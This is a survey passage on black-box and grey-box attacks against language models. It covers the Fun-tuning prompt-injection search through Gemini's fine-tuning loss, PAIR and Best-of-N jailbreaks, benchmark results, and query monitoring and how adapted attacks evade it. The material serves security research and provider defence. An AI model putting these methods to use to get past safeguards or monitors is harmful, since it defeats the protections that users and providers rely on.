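Providers have since withdrawn log-probabilities from many of their best models. OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion*, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, lists both log-probabilities and logit bias. Callers can set a bias from −100 to 100 and request up to 20 log-probabilities per token. But OpenAI warns there that support differs between models, so the listing doesn't mean that every model offers both features.

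According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, callers must leave out the log-probability settings unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which probably follows the same rule as its predecessor.

According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning also makes a search for "Sure" less practical. The model writes a long passage before the visible reply, and that passage can differ from run to run, so the first visible token would be a poor measure of the effect of a small change to the prompt.

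Even with reasoning off, support for log-probabilities has been uneven. Developers in the 2026 thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5.1 returned at least five log-probabilities per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave a server error if the caller asked for more. A later test on GPT-5.4 returned 20, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An attacker may therefore have to test a model to find out what it returns.

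It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra supports logit bias. *Using GPT-6* doesn't list it among the settings to remove. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, said in August 2025 that reasoning models don't support it. If OpenAI applies the same rule, the threshold search and the rounding attack are impossible on GPT-6 Astra. The rounding attack would be difficult even with logit bias, because callers can't set the temperature to zero.

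Google went from promoting log-probabilities to withdrawing them within about a year. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced them for the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In 2026, developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had suddenly begun to fail on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The developer J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at the time. The reply leaves open whether Gemini 4 will return them.

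Callers who reach Claude through OpenAI's SDK can't use log-probabilities or logit bias. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both as "Ignored", and the log-probability field in the response is always empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, so they can't be made to choose tokens deterministically, which the rounding attack requires.

Some other hosts still list both features. The API of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, accepts log-probability and logit-bias settings in the same request. This reveals almost nothing new about an unmodified open-weight model, since an attacker can download the model and read every logit. The risk is greater if a customer has fine-tuned the model and kept the new weights private, because the API then returns log-probabilities that an attacker can't get from a public copy.

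## Training loss reported by fine-tuning services

Removing log-probabilities from an API does not hide them if the company reports similar numbers elsewhere. Several providers run fine-tuning services, which train a closed model further on a customer's examples and report the loss during training. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss to search for prompt injections against Google's Gemini models.

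### What a customer sets and reads

The customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The service then trains a private copy of the model, which the customer can use but not download.

Customers can usually adjust a few settings, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains. The number of epochs is how many times the model goes through all the examples. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each change to its weights, and the learning rate controls how large each change is.

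The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the desired replies. Customers use it to decide when to stop training. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on examples held back for testing, the model has started to memorise the training data.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, including what it refuses, so providers screen uploaded examples for harmful content, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes. Fun-tuning leaves the model almost unchanged and uses the service only to obtain the training loss it reports.

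### From a loss to a probability

For a prompt x and a reply y, the standard training loss is the sum that developers maximise in refusal training, with the sign reversed:

L = −log P(y | x)

Anyone who can read it for a prompt and reply of their choice knows how probable the model finds that reply.

An advantage of the training loss over the log-probabilities that chat APIs return is that it covers any reply the customer puts in the training file, however unlikely. An API that lists only the top 20 tokens gives no log-probability for a reply whose first token ranks 21st or lower.

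A model's weights normally change after every batch of training, so each batch's loss describes a different version of the model. With a tiny learning rate, the weights hardly change, so every loss describes the original model. Labunets and colleagues confirmed this for Gemini by finding that the reported losses were identical across a wide range of very small learning rates.

Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so the team compared it with the average log-probabilities that another Google service returned for Gemini's replies. The results fitted the formula

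reported loss = K(x) − log P(y | x)

where K is an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt. It may arise because Google also counted how well the model predicts the prompt itself.

Suppose an attacker plants text in a web page that a chatbot reads, to make the chatbot answer "ostrich" when a user asks it to name a bird. The search for this text keeps the reply fixed and changes the prompt, so K changes too. K would not matter if the attacker compared different replies to one prompt.

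| Planted text | Probability of "ostrich" | −log P | K | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.018 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| First change | 0.045 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Second change | 0.060 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

The second change is the best, but the reported loss favours the first. The attacker still makes progress because the first change also raises the probability.

Labunets and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemini. With long replies to ten different questions, the reported loss correlated almost perfectly with the log-probabilities. A real search is harder because the candidates differ by a single token and the reply is often short. The team therefore also took three questions with short answers, made ten versions of each by adding random tokens, and picked the version with the lowest reported loss. Across 100 repetitions per question, the chosen version was usually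 among the best few by log-probability, though not always the best.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks through fine-tuning services as black-box. Labunets and colleagues call theirs grey-box, which fits better because the attacker reads the loss. They also knew the tokenizer, since Gemini shares it with Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Knowing it helped them format the training examples, because the tuning API didn't support conversations, so they had to type the turn markers themselves.

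### Forty injections against Gemini

The team took 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark published by Meta. In each one, a user asks about a web page, code or another document that contains a planted instruction, such as to give a false answer or send the user to a phishing site. The search put 20 tokens before the instruction and 20 after it, and left the instruction unchanged.

Each of the 45 steps used two fine-tuning jobs with 1,000 candidates each. The first job showed which of the 40 positions was most promising to change, and the second compared replacement tokens for that position. The search drew its candidates at random instead of using gradients. Gradients also brought no significant gain in *May I have your Attention?* (2025).

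Google's service shuffled the examples before training, which hid the match between losses and candidates. But it used the same shuffle for every job of the same size, so the team could work out the order once, with about 7 to 8% of positions wrong, and reuse it.

GPT-4o judged the replies. The benchmark's own questions for the judge were too lenient, because an attack could count as successful even if the reply mentioned the attacker's answer while warning the user about the planted instruction. Labunets and colleagues rewrote the questions so that an attack counted as failed if the reply made any mention of a trick.

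The researchers compared Fun-tuning with the original injections and with an ablation that used random numbers instead of the losses.

| Target | Original injection | Ablation | Fun-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The ablation is the fairer comparison because both versions of the attack tested the result of every step on the target and kept the best result for each example. This raises the success rate even if the search is no better than random. For 15 of the 40 examples, both versions also started with an extra phrase telling the model to follow the new instruction. The loss itself accounts for about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half of the total gain.

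The ablation used only the model's replies, so it also shows what an attacker can do with text-only access. It took about 15 minutes per example. Fun-tuning took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro (16 elsewhere in the paper) and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, because a fine-tuning job took roughly 10 minutes on 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes on 1.5 Flash.

The search reportedly cost less than $10 in total. Each example required 90 fine-tuning jobs, which Google then offered free of charge. The replies used for scoring cost $0.18 per example on Gemini 1.0 Pro and $0.02 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, or about $8 for 40 examples on both models. The same search would cost more on a service that charges for training.

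Fun-tuning worked worst on injections designed to send the user to a phishing site to reset a password. It succeeded in about 10% of these cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, perhaps because Google had trained the models to resist phishing. When the injection gave a false output for some Python code, it succeeded in only 40% of cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 80% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Its success rate exceeded 60% on both models in every other category. The rates for single categories are rough because there were only 40 examples in total.

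Labunets and colleagues contrast their results with Google's own tests of Gemini 1.5, in which an automated search with 15 million queries reached a success rate of at most 9%. They say their attack needs only 90 queries per example, but each query scored 1,000 candidates, for a total of 90,000 candidates per example and 3.6 million across all 40 examples. Google was also looking for strings that would work across many cases and make the model disclose sensitive information, which is harder than finding a separate string for each example.

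### How much of the attack transfers

The team also tried the finished injections on other Gemini models. The table gives some of the results at the default temperature.

| Searched on → tested on | Original injection | Ablation | Fun-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro → 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 Flash → 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash → 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
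| 1.5 Flash → 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

Labunets and colleagues conclude that their attacks transfer well to other models. The success rates are high, but the ablation's injections transferred almost as well, especially those developed on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the training loss helped much more on the model that produced it than on others. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original injections already worked almost half the time. The team suggests that this model may be better at following instructions, including planted ones.

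### What a provider can restrict

A provider could stop reporting the loss, but customers would then not know whether their training was working. Labunets and colleagues regard this conflict between usefulness and security as fundamental, though some restrictions would hurt honest customers less than others.

A minimum learning rate makes the weights change during the job, so later losses no longer describe the original model. The first loss of each job still does, because the service calculates it before changing any weights. Labunets and colleagues object that small learning rates can make training more stable. This is true of moderately small ones, but a learning rate too small to change the reported loss is useless for training, so forbidding it doesn't harm customers.

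A larger batch size hides individual losses by averaging them. If three candidates in a batch have a loss of 10.0 and a fourth has 9.2, the customer sees only the average, 9.8, and can't tell which candidate had the lower loss. Honest customers care mostly about the trend over many batches, but some need small batches to train well.

Rounding the loss would have a similar effect. Gemini's API reported five decimal places, far more than users need to judge whether training is going well. Rounding to one decimal place would hide many small differences between candidates, though large improvements would still show. Labunets and colleagues did not test this.

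Randomly reshuffling the training data for every job would hide which loss belongs to which candidate. The attacker could still submit one candidate per job, but if each job took a minute, scoring 90,000 candidates one after another would take about two months. Labunets and colleagues note that an attacker could also recover some of the losses from a shuffled job, so the real delay might be shorter.

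Screening uploaded examples is less promising against prompt injections than against harmful requests. A filter may recognise well-known phrases such as "ignore your instructions", but a training example in which the model misstates a program's output contains nothing harmful in itself.

### Changes since the disclosure

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the Gemini API's minimum learning rate from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³ and its minimum batch size from 1 to 4. Android Authority reported that Google did not comment directly on Fun-tuning but pointed to its existing safeguards against prompt injection.

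In May 2025, Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says that the company plans to bring the feature back, and gives no security reason for its absence. Also that month, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* presented Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family so far and described work on injections hidden in material such as emails.

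Google still offers fine-tuning on its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, which uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example, lists customer settings for the number of epochs, the learning rate multiplier and the size of the trained add-on, but none for batch size. It documents the loss reported at each training step only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is unclear what customers can see for newer models. Labunets and colleagues did not run their attack on this platform.

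OpenAI raised its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, while the team was testing GPT-4 models. The team had not reported anything to OpenAI and doesn't know why the minimum was raised. OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to start training jobs on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason there, so the closure is not evidence that the company considers reporting the training loss a security risk.

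Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of some OpenAI models but limits who can use it. It extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, GPT-5 can be fine-tuned only by invitation, and only with a method that grades the model's own outputs. This method has no fixed reply to compare those outputs with, so it would not naturally produce the loss that Fun-tuning needs.

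No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a 2026 model. The results might be weaker, partly because many newer models reason before they reply. Google Cloud explains that supervised fine-tuning leaves out this reasoning and trains the model to give the example reply directly. The loss would then measure how likely the model is to give the attacker's reply without reasoning first, which may differ a lot from how likely it is to give that reply after reasoning.

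## Attacks that use only the model's replies

An attacker without access to weights, log-probabilities or training loss can still send a prompt, read the reply and try again. This requires no knowledge of the tokenizer, and a provider can't prevent it by withholding more numerical data. Methods differ in how much the attacker learns from each reply.

| Method | What the attacker uses from a reply | Most queries per request in the original test |
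|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt written by a person | Nothing | 1 |
| PAIR: another model rewrites the prompt | The full text and a judge's score | 90 |
| Best-of-N: random variations | Whether the attack has succeeded | 10,000 |

### Prompts written by people

Many early jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote and shared, such as stories, personas and false claims of authority. Someone who reads a refusal can guess what caused it and revise the prompt, but many users paste in a prompt that worked for someone else.

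In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested fixed prompts on four closed models in July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, combined them at random into 1,000 prompts, and had experts put together 500 more. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

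| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Some combinations included made-up assistant turns or system prompts, so the attacker had slightly more than text-only access. Finding no such prompt in 1,000 random combinations doesn't rule one out, since the true share could still be as high as about 0.4%. The experts also did not tailor their prompts to any one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system they tried, although the time they needed on some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

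### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses one language model to jailbreak another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attack fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and score, and writes a new prompt.

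The wording of a refusal can reveal what triggered it. Suppose a model has learned to refuse poems about penguins. If it replies that it can't write about penguins but offers to write a poem about the sea, the attacker model can infer that the topic caused the refusal, rather than the request for a poem.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each of 100 harmful requests.

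| Target | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The query counts leave out failed attacks, so the low figure for Claude Instant comes from only three successes. For comparison, the team's GCG runs used about 256,000 queries per request. Ten popular prompts written by people averaged a 20% success rate on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4, so the rewriting helped.

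The judge, Llama Guard, had missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks in a set labelled by experts. These misses matter less than false positives, because the attack continues after a miss, while a false positive ends the search and counts as a success. Llama Guard can't have made many false positives on Claude 2.1, where it classed none of the replies to up to 90 prompts per request as successful jailbreaks.

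When Xu and colleagues ran PAIR on newer models, it succeeded on 80% of requests to Qwen3-235B and 54.5% to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 16.5% to o1-mini and 14% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method that doesn't learn from refusals. A program randomly changes capitalization, scrambles letters and replaces some characters, so "a poem about penguins" might become "a pOem abuot pengUims". It sends one variant after another until a reply passes the judge or it has sent N variants. The changes alter the tokens, but the attacker doesn't need to know how.

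The team used 159 harmful requests and manually checked every reply that the judge counted as a success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unmodified. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 variants and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, the corresponding rates were 50% and 89%.

Some of the attack's success comes from repetition alone, since a model's replies to the same prompt vary. But on three models, 500 altered prompts had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of 500 identical ones. A prompt that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when the team sent it again. The attack therefore finds prompts that make a harmful reply more likely, but its success still depends partly on chance.

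Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, 41% after 100 tries would mean about 0.5% per try, and the attack would pass 99% after 1,000. The real rate rises much more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, and most of the later tries go to the hard ones.

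For text, forecasts based on the first 1,000 variants missed the success rate at 10,000 variants by an average of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law, so forecasts for much larger numbers of variants are less certain.

Xu and colleagues measured much lower success rates for Best-of-N, including 4.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11% on Llama 3 8B. But their runs on Llama 3 used an average of only 28,781 tokens, fewer than three for each of the 10,000 variants in a full run. They must have stopped far earlier, so their results don't show how well newer models would withstand a full run.

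### Seven models and five kinds of prompt

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared five families of 50 prompts each on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The families were direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing (such as research for a novel), commands to override the safety rules, and obfuscation (including ciphers, leetspeak, separated letters and other languages). Their threat model lets the attacker adapt, but in the experiment each model received each prompt once, on 1 November 2026.

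The judge, Phi-4 14B, was also one of the seven targets. It labelled each reply as harmful, partial, a refusal or confused. The table counts harmful and partial replies as successes, except in the last column.

| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | All | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 62% | 94% | 36% | 72% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 2% | 82% | 6% | 60% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
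| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 6% | 66% | 8% | 62% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 14% | 56% | 4% | 56% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 6% | 32% | 0% | 62% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6% | 26% | 0% | 60% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 64% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Across the seven models combined, obfuscation had the highest success rate (62.3%), followed by hypothetical framing (53.4%), role-play (14.0%), override commands (8.0%) and direct requests (7.7%). Obfuscation was also notably consistent, succeeding at least 56% of the time on every model, while hypothetical framing ranged from 18% to 94%. Niloy and Rahaman stress that obfuscation had some success on every model, but so did role-play and hypothetical framing.

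Fifty prompts are too few to rank the models by their resistance to obfuscation. The 95% confidence interval is about 58 to 83% for Mistral's 72% and about 42 to 69% for Gemma's 56%. A chi-squared test on the whole column gives a p-value of about 0.8, so seven equally vulnerable models would often differ this much by chance.

Larger gaps are more reliable. Llama 3 answered 32 of the 50 obfuscated prompts and 9 of the 50 hypothetical ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Qwen answered slightly more hypothetical prompts than obfuscated ones, 33 to 31. Even a clear gap may not hold for other prompts, because every model received the same 50 in each family. Pooling the models gives 350 replies but no new prompts.

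The overall rates come from 250 replies per model, which is enough to rank the models roughly. Niloy and Rahaman found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models, without correcting for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, about nine pairs would remain significant. Six of these pair Mistral with each of the other models. In the other three, Llama 3.2 did worse than Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Qwen did worse than Llama 3. The rest of the order is uncertain.

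The choice of judge casts more doubt on the results than the sample size does. Only about 45 of the 1,750 replies received the "harmful" label, and one of those came from Llama 3.1. In a preliminary check, a non-expert labeller also found much lower harm rates than the judge did. Many of the replies counted as partial successes for obfuscation may be garbled or harmless. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 or ROT13 in earlier tests, yet its obfuscation rate here is 60%.

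A second judge, which searched for stock refusal phrases, put the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 at 40.8%, making it look the most vulnerable of the seven models. The judge's phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones, such as "I can’t". This mistake accounts for at least 49 of the 102 supposed successes against Llama 3.1.

### One prompt and no second try

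Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, limit the attacker to a single prompt. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The team tested eight open-weight models, from Gemma 3N E4B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, both in plain form and disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Some of these techniques search for a prompt that works on another model, but none adapts to the target's replies.

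The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. The average increase for the three smaller models was about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. These models may have recognised the disguise as a jailbreak or failed to understand the request, or the judge may have misclassified the replies.

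Role-play and templates had the highest success rate, at 35.7%, followed by prompts that put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings and Unicode tricks were among the weakest, at 12.0% to 14.9%. Niloy and Rahaman earlier found nearly the opposite, with 14.0% for role-play and 62.3% for obfuscation. The studies differ in models, prompts and judges, so neither gives a general ranking of techniques.

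The MLCommons judge also made many errors. On replies labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe replies at that rate throughout the benchmark, every model would have had a measured unsafe rate of at least 37.9%. The rate of wrong flags must therefore be much lower on most benchmark replies, perhaps because many are plain refusals, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

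A single-prompt test is repeatable and treats every model alike, but it omits PAIR and Best-of-N. It also omits the simplest form of persistence, trying the plain request after a disguised one fails. For the three models with negative results, an attacker allowed both attempts would do at least as well as with the plain request alone. The benchmark also excludes closed models and multi-turn conversations.

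Defences can perform differently against an attacker who keeps trying. Niloy and Rahaman found that a safety reminder in the system prompt cut successes on Mistral from 10 of 20 prompts to 2, according to the phrase-matching judge. Xu and colleagues tested a similar reminder on another version of Mistral 7B, where it reduced PAIR's success rate by only 15% and Best-of-N's by 1%. On Llama 3, it reduced them by 78% and 100% respectively.

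### Why providers need to watch the queries

Keeping the weights secret doesn't hinder any of these attacks, but limiting queries can. Under a limit of 200 messages a day, one account would need 50 days to send 10,000 Best-of-N variants. PAIR's 90 queries would fit into one day, so to stop it a provider also has to look at what the queries say. On GPT-4, a successful PAIR attack took about 24 queries on average, most of them failed attempts at the same harmful request. An attacker who can easily open 100 accounts can spread the queries among them, so account checks matter too.

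In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a search whose only feedback was whether a guard had flagged each query. The search succeeded against guards deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but it took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and triggered many flags. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it thinks ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. It recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across their traffic.

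In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring. Their system converts each query to a vector and groups it with earlier queries of similar meaning, whichever account they came from. When a group reaches five queries, a second model reads a sample of them together. If it classifies the group as harmful, the system blocks every later query assigned to that group.

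The team tested 35 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful when the guard let through a prompt containing the full request. When the guard judged each query separately, PAIR succeeded on 80% of the requests, with up to 9,600 queries per request. Adding the group monitor reduced this to 9% and also stopped Best-of-N. But attackers who know about such monitoring can adapt to it, and in the same study adapted attacks succeeded on up to 100% of the requests. Blocking a whole group can also shut out ordinary users with similar questions.

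Monitoring is least useful when an attack needs few attempts. In Timm and colleagues' test, 6.3% of random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need to try about 16 on average to find one. An attacker can also search for a prompt on an open-weight model and send the provider only the finished one, as with transferred suffixes. If the target is a downloaded model, no provider can count the queries or close the account.
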